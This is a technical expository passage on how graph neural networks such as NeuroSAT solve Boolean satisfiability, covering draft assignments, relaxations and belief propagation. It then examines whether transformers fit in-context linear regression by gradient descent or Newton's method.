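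This readout is hard to fault. Two-means clustering, unlike a probe, needs no training, and it has no access to the formula. Trying both options adds only one extra guess. Solutions are also rare. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) found a median of seven solutions per formula in a similar set with 3 to 40 variables.

Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, tested how closely the clusters are tied to the network's output. They removed the voting layer from a simplified NeuroSAT with vectors of 16 numbers and classified each formula by how well its literals separated into two clusters. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. With a threshold chosen on the training formulas,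 this method classified 85 per cent of formulas correctly, the same as the model with its voting layer. The separation is therefore about as informative as the vote, but this doesn't show that the voting layer measures the separation, since the two methods could be wrong about different formulas.

They also took all the formulas that the network had correctly classified as satisfiable and that they could decode, and averaged the vectors of the true literals and of the false literals separately. True literals from different formulas lay close to the "true" average and far from the "false" one, and false literals did the reverse. The network therefore uses the same code for truth values across formulas. One can decode a literal from its distances to the two averages, without clustering the literals or working out which cluster holds the true ones.

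NeuroSAT cannot solve the three-variable formula above, which comes from *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026). Each of its six literals appears in exactly two clauses, and every clause has two literals. All literals therefore get the same messages, and their vectors stay identical however many rounds the network runs. If we replace the last two clauses with (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) and (¬x₂ ∨ x₃), the formula has no solution, yet the vectors are the same as before. Random formulas rarely have this much symmetry. Peltonen and Wattenhofer found that message passing quickly distinguishes most literals in random formulas, but for some industrial formulas it never distinguishes enough of them to predict a solution. The later networks of Mojžíšek and colleagues start from random vectors, which breaks such ties. Plots of those networks show scattered points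 separating into two groups, but the initial scatter comes only from the random starting vectors.

### Before the solution appears

Refinement requires a draft that improves along the way, so two clusters at the end are not enough to show it. Selsam and colleagues described a more abrupt process, in which nearly every literal votes weakly for "unsatisfiable" for several rounds. A few scattered literals then change, and suddenly all the literals vote strongly for "satisfiable", after which the vectors stop moving. When the researchers plotted the literal vectors in two dimensions and coloured them by their final truth values, the colours were mixed until this late transition. They doubted that the network provides any useful information before it finds a solution. If they are right, NeuroSAT would resemble the running tally of coin flips more than Newton's method.

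However, the colours show the final values, so a draft assignment with a quarter of its variables still wrong would also look mixed. The votes could also jump while the draft improves gradually, because an assignment that leaves even one clause unsatisfied doesn't solve the formula. The abruptness also depends partly on the training task. When Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some solution makes it true, they saw no sudden transition and got reasonable predictions within a few rounds.

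Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, found a draft much earlier. They ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on satisfiable random formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and three literals per clause. About 90 per cent of the variation among the literal vectors lay along a single direction, the first principal component. They counted a literal as true if its coordinate in this direction was positive and false if it was negative. This rule gave consistent values to all but 2 to 7 per cent of the variables, averaged over rounds. For the rest, they took the literal with the larger coordinate as true. During roughly the first 30 rounds, tens of variables changed value in each round and the draft moved closer to a solution. After that, fewer than two changed per round. The hidden state therefore holds a complete assignment that later rounds partly overwrite, which fits refinement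 rather than assembly.

The draft after the first round was exactly the majority vote, which makes a variable true if it appears at least as often plain as negated. This is a modest result, because the vectors can contain only counts at that point. All literals start out identical, so when every clause has three literals, all clauses receive the same sum and send back the same message. A literal's new vector then depends only on how many clauses it appears in, and any readout that increases with that number gives the majority vote.

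Later rounds are more informative. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one there, so flipping a variable breaks exactly the clauses it supports. When all variables in the three-variable formula are true, x₁ supports the first clause, x₃ supports the second, and x₂ supports none. Flipping x₂ therefore breaks no clause, and it solves the formula. In NeuroSAT, variables that supported no clauses had coordinates near zero, those that supported more clauses lay further out, and the flips happened near zero. The position of the flips is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, since under almost any mechanism a variable near zero is the most likely to cross it. The link between support and distance from zero could also come partly from how many clauses a literal appears in, because a literal in many clauses tends to support more of them.

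The clause vectors are harder to explain in this way, since every clause has three literals and the number that are true depends on the assignment. Shoham and colleagues found that the clause vectors encode this number. In formulas with about four clauses per variable, 89 per cent of the clauses with a single true literal fell on the expected side of a fixed cut-off. So the clause vectors appear to respond to the current draft assignment. When NeuroSAT failed to find a solution, its encoding of support was noisier.

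Shoham and colleagues then rewrote NeuroSAT as a short program. It starts from the majority vote, computes the support of each variable, and then flips variables one at a time, mostly those with little support. This last step resembles WalkSAT, a classic algorithm that repeatedly flips a variable in an unsatisfied clause. They present the program as a guide to the network's principles rather than an exact copy, and make no claim about what governs the first 30 rounds. That is a large gap, because NeuroSAT was trained on runs of 26 rounds, which end before the flipping phase begins.

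They also trained a simpler network to reproduce NeuroSAT's vectors. It recomputes its clause vectors from the literal vectors in every round, so only the literal vectors, which contain the draft, carry information from one round to the next. On formulas with four clauses per variable, it solved 45 per cent, against 67 per cent for NeuroSAT. Much of the ability to solve formulas therefore remains without a separate memory for clauses.

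### Counting broken clauses

Mojžíšek and colleagues counted the clauses that the network's draft assignment broke after each round. A random assignment breaks about 21 of the 228 clauses in an average SR(40) formula. The network's average count fell very fast in the first few rounds and slowly after that. Most individual runs improved steadily, but some fluctuated, especially on unsatisfiable formulas, and a later draft occasionally broke more clauses than an earlier one.

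These curves come from a network that Mojžíšek and colleagues trained on assignments, unlike NeuroSAT. Its output layer gives each variable a value, so it is designed to give a readable answer after the last round. They also trained versions on the single bit and decoded them by clustering. The version closest to NeuroSAT solved 59 per cent of the satisfiable SR(40) formulas and left an average of 1.27 broken clauses across all of them. The unsolved formulas must therefore have averaged about three each, so a failed run typically ended with an assignment that satisfied almost 99 per cent of the clauses. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vectors hold nothing useful until a solution appears.

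The best possible assignment for an unsatisfiable formula from this generator breaks exactly one clause. The network trained on assignments reached that minimum for 96 per cent of the unsatisfiable formulas in SR(40), so it can improve a draft assignment even when no solution exists.

### More rounds for larger formulas

NeuroSAT can solve formulas much larger than those in its training set if it runs for longer. It solved under 10 per cent of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in the 26 rounds used in training, and 25 per cent in four times as many rounds. Selsam and colleagues also translated colouring, clique and similar problems on small graphs into logic formulas. NeuroSAT solved 85 per cent of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas this produced in 512 rounds, although it had trained only on random formulas.

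Mojžíšek and colleagues measured how the number of rounds grows with formula size for two of their assignment-trained networks, one trained on formulas with up to 40 variables and the other on formulas with up to 100. Each run stopped at a solution or after 100 rounds. The number after "SR" in the table is the number of variables, and the percentages refer to satisfiable formulas.

| Test set | Solved, trained on up to 40 variables | Mean / median rounds | Solved, trained on up to 100 variables | Mean / median rounds |
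|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR40 | 79.0% | 16 / 13 | 81.2% | 15 / 12 |
| SR100 | 48.3% | 25 / 21 | 58.7% | 22 / 18 |
| SR200 | 17.0% | 32 / 30 | 68.2% | 22 / 20 |
| SR400 | 3.0% | 41 / 34 | 36.5% | 31 / 26 |

The round counts cover only the formulas that the networks solved, so they understate how hard the larger sets are. They still rise with formula size almost everywhere. More rounds help only up to a point. The first network needed at most 30 rounds for half of the SR200 formulas it solved, yet it still failed on 83 per cent of the set after 100, which suggests that most of the failed runs were stuck rather than slow. Mojžíšek and colleagues observed runs getting stuck, as well as runs reaching different solutions from different random starts. Training on larger formulas helped much more, raising the share of SR400 formulas solved from 3 to 36.5 per cent.

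The number of broken clauses falls over the rounds in the assignment-trained networks, and NeuroSAT's draft assignment moves closer to a solution. This makes it unlikely that the networks wander among assignments at random and settle when they hit a solution, which would also explain why extra rounds help.

### Is the draft used?

The evidence for refinement in NeuroSAT includes a good readout, a score that improves and a benefit from extra steps. But nobody appears to have changed the network's hidden state mid-run to see whether the solution depends on the clusters.

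In the closest experiment on NeuroSAT itself, Shoham and colleagues changed the formula. They took formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, picked three variables that each have the same value in every solution, and added a clause that those values violate, which made the formula unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT moved the three variables into the zone near zero, where values are liable to flip. When they chose three variables without fixed values, so that the formula stayed satisfiable, nothing similar happened. They checked this by eye in 100 plots. The experiment shows that the vectors are sensitive to a single conflicting clause among thousands, but changing the formula affects every later computation, including any that bypass the draft.

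Later steps certainly use the draft in a variant built by Mojžíšek and colleagues, who trained a network to turn a partly wrong assignment into a correct one. The network runs in stages. Each stage converts the previous output into definite truth values, with some randomness, and starts again from those values alone. On formulas with 100 variables, the network decided satisfiability correctly 76 per cent of the time with seven stages of 38 rounds, against 70 per cent with a single stage. But it was designed to use a draft, and part of the gain may come from making several attempts.

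Training a network on yes-or-no labels does not force it to form a draft. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether formulas with ten clauses of two literals and at most five variables could be satisfied. It was right 99.76 per cent of the time. They found that the first layer parses the clauses and that 34 units in the second layer test the 32 possible assignments in parallel. To check this, they replaced the network's internal states with ones computed from their own description of the algorithm. Replacing everything up to those 34 units changed the answer for about 1 per cent of formulas or fewer, depending on how they described the units. The network solves its task by enumeration, which would not be feasible with a trillion assignments.

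Selsam and colleagues also trained NeuroSAT's architecture on a dataset in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. The network learned to recognise those contradictions instead of searching for solutions. Its literals again formed two clusters, but one held the literals involved in the contradiction, so two clusters need not stand for true and false.

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) uses activation patching on networks that plan delivery routes, and describes earlier studies of such solvers as exclusively correlational. A similar test on NeuroSAT would be simple. Halfway through a run, one could swap the vectors and memory of x with those of ¬x for a few variables, which would flip their values in the draft without changing the others. If the network uses the draft, the vectors of the clauses containing those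 variables should change in the next round to match the new values, even if later rounds flip the variables back.

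## Whether the logic solver performs continuous optimisation

The number of broken clauses falls as these networks run, but it has no gradient to follow, because it stays the same when the vectors move slightly and jumps when a variable changes value. The claim that NeuroSAT follows a gradient therefore requires an objective that depends smoothly on the vectors. Hůla and colleagues took theirs from Goemans and Williamson's *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995). It is a continuous relaxation, which rewrites a problem with yes-or-no variables using real numbers or vectors.

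### From truth values to vectors

The relaxation applies to MAX-2-SAT, the task of satisfying as many clauses as possible in a formula whose clauses have at most two literals. The derivation starts by giving each variable xᵢ a number yᵢ that is either 1 or −1. Another number, y₀, also 1 or −1, stands for "true". Then xᵢ is true if yᵢ = y₀ and false if yᵢ = −y₀, and the literal ¬xᵢ has the number −yᵢ. y₀ is necessary because the score below contains only products of two of these numbers, which don't change if all the signs flip.

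For a literal with number a, the expression (1 − y₀a)/2 is 1 if the literal is false and 0 if it is true. A clause fails only if both of its literals are false, so its score is

1 − (1 − y₀a)/2 × (1 − y₀b)/2 = (3 + y₀a + y₀b − ab)/4

This equals 1 for a satisfied clause and 0 for a broken one. So far the problem is the same as before. The relaxation lets every y be a vector of length 1 and replaces products with dot products:

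score = (3 + y₀·a + y₀·b − a·b)/4

Vectors that point along y₀ or directly away from it reproduce the ordinary assignments. All other directions are new, intermediate states.

Take the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), whose only solution makes both variables true. Most of the terms cancel when we add the three scores, leaving

S = (9 + y₀·y₁ + y₀·y₂ + y₁·y₂)/4

| Position of the vectors | y₀·y₁ | y₀·y₂ | y₁·y₂ | S |
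|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three perpendicular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| y₁ = y₂, at 60 degrees from y₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.75 |
| y₁ = y₂ = y₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The gradient of S with respect to y₁ is (y₀ + y₂)/4. A gradient step adds a small multiple of y₀ + y₂ to y₁ and rescales the result to length 1. In general, a clause with literal vectors a and b contributes (y₀ − b)/4 to the gradient with respect to a. This is zero if b = y₀, since the other literal already satisfies the clause, and it is largest if b = −y₀. Computing a variable's gradient requires only y₀ and the vectors of the variables it shares clauses with, which is roughly the information that NeuroSAT's messages carry.

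The relaxed problem is much easier than the original. S is linear in the dot products, and the possible tables of dot products are the positive semidefinite matrices (symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues) with ones on the diagonal. These matrices form a convex set, so every local optimum is a global one, and solvers can get as close to it as desired in a reasonable time. *Low-rank semidefinite programming for the MAX2SAT problem* (2018) instead optimises the vectors directly, using a procedure from *The Mixing method* (2017) that updates one vector at a time without a step size. This procedure reaches the global optimum if the vectors have more than √(2n) entries, where n is the number of variables. It is a form of coordinate descent, so this objective can be optimised without gradient descent.

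Rounding turns the optimised vectors back into truth values. Goemans and Williamson cut the space in half with a random plane through the origin and make a variable true if its vector is on the same side as y₀. The plane separates two vectors with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. In the 60-degree state above, y₁ and y₂ coincide, so they land together on y₀'s side two times out of three. When they do, the rounded assignment satisfies all three clauses, and otherwise it satisfies two. The average is 2.67, below the relaxed score of 2.75.

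The same calculation gives a guarantee for any formula. A clause's score is the sum of three terms of the form (1 − cos θ)/4, where θ is the angle between two vectors, one of which may have its sign flipped. After rounding, each term averages θ/(2π). The ratio of this average to the relaxed value is at least 0.87856, with the minimum at about 134 degrees. The best relaxed score is at least as high as the best score of any true/false assignment, so rounding the best relaxed solution satisfies, on average, at least 87.8 per cent as many clauses as the best assignment.

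Researchers later raised this figure to 0.940. *Tight approximability of MAX 2-SAT and relatives, under UGC* (Brakensiek, Huang and Zwick, 2023) proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture is an unproven assumption about how hard a related problem is. We can learn little about NeuroSAT from these guarantees, because even a random assignment satisfies about 91 per cent of the clauses in an average SR(40) formula.

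### Scoring NeuroSAT's vectors

Hůla and colleagues ran their simplified NeuroSAT on several hundred random formulas with two-literal clauses and computed the relaxed score after every round. They used only the vectors of the plain literals, because the relaxation assumes that ¬x has the opposite vector to x. They shifted these vectors to average zero and scaled them to length 1. NeuroSAT has no vector for "true", so they estimated y₀ by averaging the vectors of all literals that were true in the solution they decoded at the end. In the runs they plot, the score rose over the rounds but stayed below the value a conventional solver found for the same formula.

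They suspected that a poor estimate of y₀ caused part of this gap. When they further optimised the vectors after round 40 with a gradient-based solver, the gap closed for most formulas. For one formula, they show which dot products changed, and the largest changes involved y₀.

Another possible explanation is that the vectors can give a clause a higher score than any real assignment can. For example, if a and b lie on opposite sides of y₀, each at 60 degrees from it, then y₀·a and y₀·b are 0.5 and a·b is −0.5, so the clause scores 1.125. The relaxation of Brakensiek and colleagues rules this out with extra conditions called triangle inequalities, which the version used in the test lacks. A network whose vectors settled exactly on a satisfying assignment could therefore still fall short of the solver's value, and further optimisation would close the gap by moving the vectors away from that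 assignment.

The rising score is weak evidence that the network takes gradient steps. Unit vectors in random directions have dot products that average zero, which gives a score of about three quarters of the number of clauses. Vectors that represent a satisfying assignment score the full number, so the curve must rise from one to the other however the network gets there. A program could look up the solution to the three-clause formula in a table and slide y₁ and y₂ from perpendicular positions to y₀ at the same rate. S would rise smoothly from 2.25 to 3 without the program calculating any gradient. A local search such as WalkSAT would also produce a curve that mostly rises. Taking y₀ from the final solution makes the test even easier to pass, because the score then partly measures how close the vectors are to where the run ended.

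A stronger test would compare directions. For each variable, the gradient is

gᵢ = ¼ Σ s(y₀ − b), summed over the clauses that contain xᵢ

where s is 1 if xᵢ appears plain and −1 if it appears negated, and b is the vector of the clause's other literal. After removing the part of gᵢ that points along yᵢ, which would only change the vector's length, one could measure the cosine between gᵢ and the actual change in yᵢ. The estimate of y₀ should come from other formulas, and so should any preconditioning matrix. The cosine would also have to be higher than the one between the actual change and a straight path to the final vectors, since a lookup program would follow that path.

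The first round would be of little use in this test, because almost any mechanism would produce a majority vote there. If the other vectors point in random directions, the b terms roughly cancel and gᵢ points towards "true" when xᵢ appears more often without negation than with it. This is the majority vote that Shoham and colleagues found in NeuroSAT's first round. The most informative cases are variables whose value in the solution goes against the majority, in the rounds when the gradient and the straight path still differ.

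Hůla and colleagues did not compare directions. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how the messages and updates "optimise" the vectors, and they describe their study as mainly empirical.

### Belief propagation as a rival reading

NeuroSAT also resembles belief propagation, an older algorithm that passes messages between variables and clauses to estimate each variable's marginal probability, which is the share of all solutions in which that variable is true. Each clause sends a variable an estimate of the probability that the clause's other literals are all false, so that this variable must satisfy the clause. The variable combines the messages from its other clauses and sends the result back. The estimated marginals are exact if the graph has no loops and approximate otherwise.

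Marginal probabilities alone may not identify a solution. In the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), each variable is true in one of the two solutions, so both probabilities are one half. A procedure called decimation turns probabilities into an assignment by fixing the variables with the most extreme estimates, simplifying the formula and running the algorithm again. Survey propagation, a refinement from statistical physics, adds a third value, "undecided", for variables that can still take either value. Its messages give the probability that a clause requires a variable to take a particular value.

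Guided by this resemblance, Hůla and colleagues applied decimation to NeuroSAT. They treated a literal's distances to the average "true" and "false" vectors as marginal probabilities, fixed the variables close to either average, and ran the network again on the simplified formula. They also ran the network from several random starting vectors, which led to different solutions for many formulas. A single start solved 80 per cent of the satisfiable SR(40) formulas, and 32 starts solved 89.1 per cent. Sixteen starts followed by one round of decimation, which also uses at most 32 runs per formula, solved 94 per cent. For Sudoku puzzles written as logic formulas, the corresponding figures were 17.5, 47 and 51.5 per cent.

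These gains show that NeuroSAT's distances indicate which values are safe to fix, but an optimiser's vectors could do the same. Restarts also help any search that can get stuck, including WalkSAT. NeuroSAT settles on one solution, and which one depends on the starting vectors. This is harder to reconcile with belief propagation, which estimates a formula's marginal probabilities. Those probabilities don't depend on where the algorithm starts, although the estimates can when the graph has loops.

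The two methods also succeed on different formulas. A single run of belief propagation solved 42 per cent of the satisfiable SR(40) formulas but 0.5 per cent of formulas derived from logic circuits, where NeuroSAT solved 85 per cent from a single start. Their architectures also differ. In belief propagation, the message from a clause to a variable leaves out what that variable sent to the clause, so every line in the graph needs its own messages. A NeuroSAT clause sends the same message to all its literals. A literal might learn to subtract its own contribution, but nobody has shown that it does.

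Survey propagation is known for solving random formulas that have almost as many clauses per variable as they can without becoming unsatisfiable. For clauses with three literals, this limit is about 4.267. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) estimated that, on very large formulas of this kind, survey propagation with decimation works up to about 4.2 clauses per variable and NeuroSAT up to about 3.8. For clauses with four literals, where the limit is 9.931, the estimates are 9.7 and at most 8.1. They trained their NeuroSAT on formulas with up to 256 variables, where short loops in the graph make survey propagation unreliable. Learning that algorithm may therefore have been of little benefit during training.

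### Training on a relaxed objective

If NeuroSAT already optimises a relaxation, training it directly on one might be expected to work at least as well. Hůla and colleagues tried this with formulas whose clauses can have any length, using the loss

v = Σ over clauses of the product of (1 − a·y₀)/2 over the clause's literal vectors a

If we read (1 + a·y₀)/2 as the probability that a literal is true, v is the expected number of broken clauses when every variable gets its value independently. Unlike the semidefinite relaxation, v contains no dot products between variables and is not convex.

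The network trained on this loss classified about 73 per cent of formulas correctly, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary NeuroSAT. Plain gradient descent on the vectors, using the same loss, reached about 65 per cent. The difference from ordinary NeuroSAT is larger than it looks, because the two relaxed methods classify a formula as satisfiable only if they find a solution. They are therefore right about all the unsatisfiable formulas, which make up half of the test set. These accuracies mean that the network solved about 46 per cent of the satisfiable formulas, and gradient descent solved about 30 per cent.

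| Method | Satisfiable SR(40) formulas solved |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent on v | about 30% |
| Belief propagation, one run | 42% |
| Network trained on v | about 46% |
| NeuroSAT, one start | 80% |
| NeuroSAT, 32 starts | 89.1% |
| NeuroSAT, 16 starts and decimation | 94% |

The comparison makes it unlikely that NeuroSAT performs plain gradient descent on v, but it could still be optimising something else. A loss that counts broken clauses is also a poor match for the task, since it doesn't distinguish three formulas with one broken clause each from two solved formulas and one with three broken clauses. Mojžíšek and colleagues saw this trade-off in their own networks. A network trained on a similar clause-based loss left an average of 0.91 clauses broken and solved 51.6 per cent of the satisfiable SR(40) formulas, while the same architecture trained on known solutions left 1.95 clauses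 broken but solved 68.8 per cent.

They also concluded that whatever objective their networks implicitly optimise is not convex, because runs got stuck and different starts led to different solutions. The semidefinite relaxation has no false optima, and most of their networks used vectors of 64 numbers, enough to meet the √(2n) condition for up to about 2,000 variables. Too few dimensions would therefore not explain why runs got stuck on formulas with 40 or 100 variables. However, the relaxation covers only clauses with at most two literals, and their formulas had longer ones. A convex objective could still lead to different solutions from different starts if several assignments share the best score, but runs would not get stuck. Nobody has written down the objective, so the claim that the networks descend it is hard to test.

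### Gradient steps as message passing

A network of this kind can certainly carry out gradient steps on a relaxation. Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, explain this with Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many lines as possible running between them. In the relaxation, every node has a unit vector, and neighbours should point in opposite directions. A gradient step is

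vᵢ ← normalise(vᵢ − η Σ vⱼ), summed over the neighbours j of node i

where η is the step length and "normalise" rescales the vector to length 1. Each node only has to add up its neighbours' vectors, so this is already a round of message passing. Their network, OptGNN, puts a learned matrix in each layer:

vᵢ ← normalise(Mₜ [vᵢ ; Σ vⱼ])

The square brackets stack the two vectors into one. If Mₜ leaves vᵢ unchanged and multiplies the sum by −η, the layer performs exactly the gradient step above.

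They extended this to a broad class of constraint problems that includes satisfiability, proving that message passing can solve a semidefinite relaxation to within an error of ε in a number of rounds proportional to Φ⁴/ε⁴, where Φ measures the size of the problem. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better approximation than this relaxation allows. The bound on the number of rounds is very loose. With 400 three-literal clauses, Φ is about 3,200, so for an error of 0.1 the bound is around 10¹⁸ rounds, ignoring constant factors, while NeuroSAT trained with 26.

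The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Unlike NeuroSAT, OptGNN receives the gradient of the relaxed objective as an input to every layer, so training only determines how to use it. Training still moves OptGNN away from plain gradient descent. On formulas with 100 variables and 400 three-literal clauses, OptGNN left an average of 4.46 clauses unsatisfied, compared with 6.85 for plain gradient descent on the same objective. Survey propagation left 3.32, a single run of WalkSAT 0.94, and WalkSAT with 100 restarts 0.14. The learned matrices evidently improve on the gradient step, but WalkSAT, a local search method, does much better than either.

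### Rounding between rounds

In a relaxation, the vectors hold more information than truth values until the final rounding. A vector at 80 degrees from y₀ and one at 10 degrees both round to "true", but the first is much easier to flip to "false". A local search over truth values alone has no such intermediate states, so rounding during a run would lose no information.

The network that Mojžíšek and colleagues built to repair partly wrong assignments allows a rough test of this difference. It is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise in several stages. They note that it differs from their ordinary assignment-trained network only in rounding. Running the ordinary network for 100 rounds and rounding its vectors to "true" or "false" after every 20 rounds is equivalent to running five diffusion stages of 20 rounds each.

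They varied the length of the stages on formulas with 100 variables while keeping the total close to 300 rounds. The model decided satisfiability correctly for 68.7 per cent of formulas with 15 stages of 20 rounds, and for 76.7 per cent with seven stages of 42 rounds. Frequent rounding therefore lowers accuracy, as one would expect if the vectors hold useful intermediate information. But each stage also has to rebuild its clause vectors from scratch, and short stages spend a larger share of their rounds on this. Rounding only the variables' vectors and leaving the clauses' vectors alone could separate the two effects.

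### Training as an outer loop

Mojžíšek and colleagues describe the solver and its training as two nested optimisations. In the inner loop, the weights are fixed and the rounds of message passing change the vectors so that the draft satisfies more clauses. In the outer loop, training changes the weights so that the inner loop ends in a better state. On this account, the network works on new and larger formulas because its weights encode a procedure for solving them rather than a set of answers.

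Training NeuroSAT is an optimisation, since gradient descent on the weights lowers a loss. This doesn't show that the inner loop, which the network runs on each formula, performs continuous optimisation, because training could also tune the settings of WalkSAT, a discrete search algorithm. Researchers knew the inner objective for the learned versions of ISTA from the start, whereas NeuroSAT's training loss uses only one bit per formula, whether it is satisfiable, and doesn't include the number of satisfied clauses.

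Mojžíšek and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the update equations of their simpler networks can be read as gradient descent. These networks rescale every vector to length 1 after each round, as a gradient method on the relaxation would, and their output layer corresponds to the rounding step. The researchers leave the derivation to future work and expect it to require a suitable metric on the vectors. They would need to justify their choice of metric independently, because Bárta's theorem shows that almost any process that settles down counts as gradient descent if the metric can be chosen freely.

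They also expect the result to be a primal-dual method, which alternately updates the variables and a set of penalties for broken constraints. The clause vectors would naturally serve as the penalties. But the variables move downhill on a shared function while the penalties move uphill on it. The effect of a variable on a penalty therefore has the opposite sign to the effect of the penalty on the variable, as with the off-diagonal entries of the two-number spiral, so the combined field is not the gradient of any function. One could look for these opposite signs in a trained network by nudging a clause vector and a variable vector separately and measuring how each affects the other's next update.

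## Transformers that fit a regression from examples: gradient descent, Newton's method or neither

Much of the debate about optimisers inside networks has centred on fitting a linear rule to a few examples, a simpler task than solving logic formulas and one with an obvious objective.

The network receives pairs (x₁, y₁), ..., (x_N, y_N) that follow the same unknown rule, y = w·x, and then has to predict y for a new input x. Each x is a list of numbers, and w is a list of the same length. Every sequence has a different w, so training can't store the answer in the network's weights, and the weights stay fixed while the network processes the sequence. The network therefore has to infer the rule from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. This ability attracted attention in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 performed new tasks after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt.

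The natural objective is the squared error of a candidate rule on the examples:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

A network could compute this from its input alone. The minimum is the ordinary least-squares solution, S⁻¹b, where S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and b = Σ yᵢxᵢ. Gradient descent is one of several ways to compute it.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, or element of its input sequence. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Token j then receives a sum of all the values, weighted by how well each key matches its query. Standard transformers pass these matches through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention leaves this out and uses the plain dot products:

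eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·qⱼ), summed over the tokens i

where eⱼ is the vector of token j and P is another learned matrix.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that such a layer can perform a gradient step. Suppose each example forms one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), the new input forms the token (x, 0), and the starting rule is w = 0. A gradient step on L with step factor η changes the rule by Δw = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so it changes the prediction for any input x by

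Δw·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is a sum of values weighted by dot products. It becomes an attention layer if the key and query matrices copy the x part of a token, the value matrix copies the y part with its sign flipped, and P multiplies by η. The layer then subtracts Δw·x from the last entry of every token. In an example token, yᵢ becomes yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ, the new rule's remaining error. In the query token, 0 becomes −Δw·x, the prediction with its sign flipped. A second layer with the same matrices takes the next gradient step, because the errors it needs have replaced the y values.

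For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = 2x, so the correct answer for the new input 3 is 6. With η = 0.1, the first layer turns the examples into (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the query token into (3, −3), so the prediction is 3. The second layer gives (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, −4.5), for a prediction of 4.5. The hidden state holds a draft answer and the errors needed to improve it, so a stack of these layers meets the definition of refinement, and the algorithm claim is also true of it.

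As with message passing that implements gradient steps, the construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with ten examples and ten numbers per input. They compared it with one gradient step, using the step length that gave the lowest average error. On 10,000 new problems, the layer and the gradient step made almost the same predictions and implied almost the same linear rule. When the inputs were larger than in training, both got worse in the same way. The trained weights also matched the constructed ones. When the researchers corrected for a scale factor that doesn't affect the output and averaged the two sets of weights, the loss did not change. This is about as strong as evidence for the algorithm claim can be, although with only one step there is no iterative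 refinement to observe.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step:

xᵢ ← (I − γS)xᵢ

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes the problem easier for gradient descent. If S has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2, a γ of 0.3 reduces the ratio between them from 5 to 2.8. With a separate step length and γ for each layer, GD++ predicted the outputs of a five-layer network almost perfectly. However, averaging the weights now increased the loss, so the evidence for this network comes only from its behaviour. The match was also looser with softmax attention. When x and y came in separate tokens, as words do in text, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because its first layer had to copy each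 y next to its x.

### Why the rate of convergence matters

For the two points above, the summed gradient at w is 5w − 10. Starting from w = 0 with a step factor of 0.1, gradient descent gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875.

Newton's iteration takes another route. It finds the inverse of S without dividing, by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

and multiplies the result by b. Here S is the number 5 and b is 10. Starting from 0.1, the iteration gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, so the estimates of w are 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992.

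| Estimate | Gradient descent | Remaining error | Newton's iteration | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Second | 1.5 | 25% | 1.5 | 25% |
| Third | 1.75 | 12.5% | 1.875 | 6.25% |
| Fourth | 1.875 | 6.25% | 1.992 | 0.39% |

Each step of gradient descent halves the error as a fraction of the answer, while each step of Newton's iteration squares it. Both converge to 2, so they differ in how much progress each step makes and not in their final accuracy. The intermediate values alone are not enough to tell them apart, because Newton's third and fourth estimates equal gradient descent's fourth and eighth. More generally, with any number of inputs, if M starts as the step factor times the identity matrix, k updates of Newton's iteration give exactly the estimate that gradient descent reaches after 2ᵏ steps.

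The gap widens when the problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that the ratio κ of the largest eigenvalue of S to the smallest is large. The number of steps required is proportional to κ for gradient descent but grows only with log κ for Newton's iteration. Newton's iteration is a second-order method because it uses the curvature of the objective (here S) as well as its gradient.

### Evidence for second-order convergence

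In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this progress in a GPT-2-type transformer with softmax attention and 12 layers with 8 attention heads each. They trained it on sequences of up to 40 examples with 20 numbers per input. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and retrained only its linear readout. The predictions improved from layer to layer in the transformer, but not in an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same task. Retraining the readout therefore does not automatically produce such improvement.

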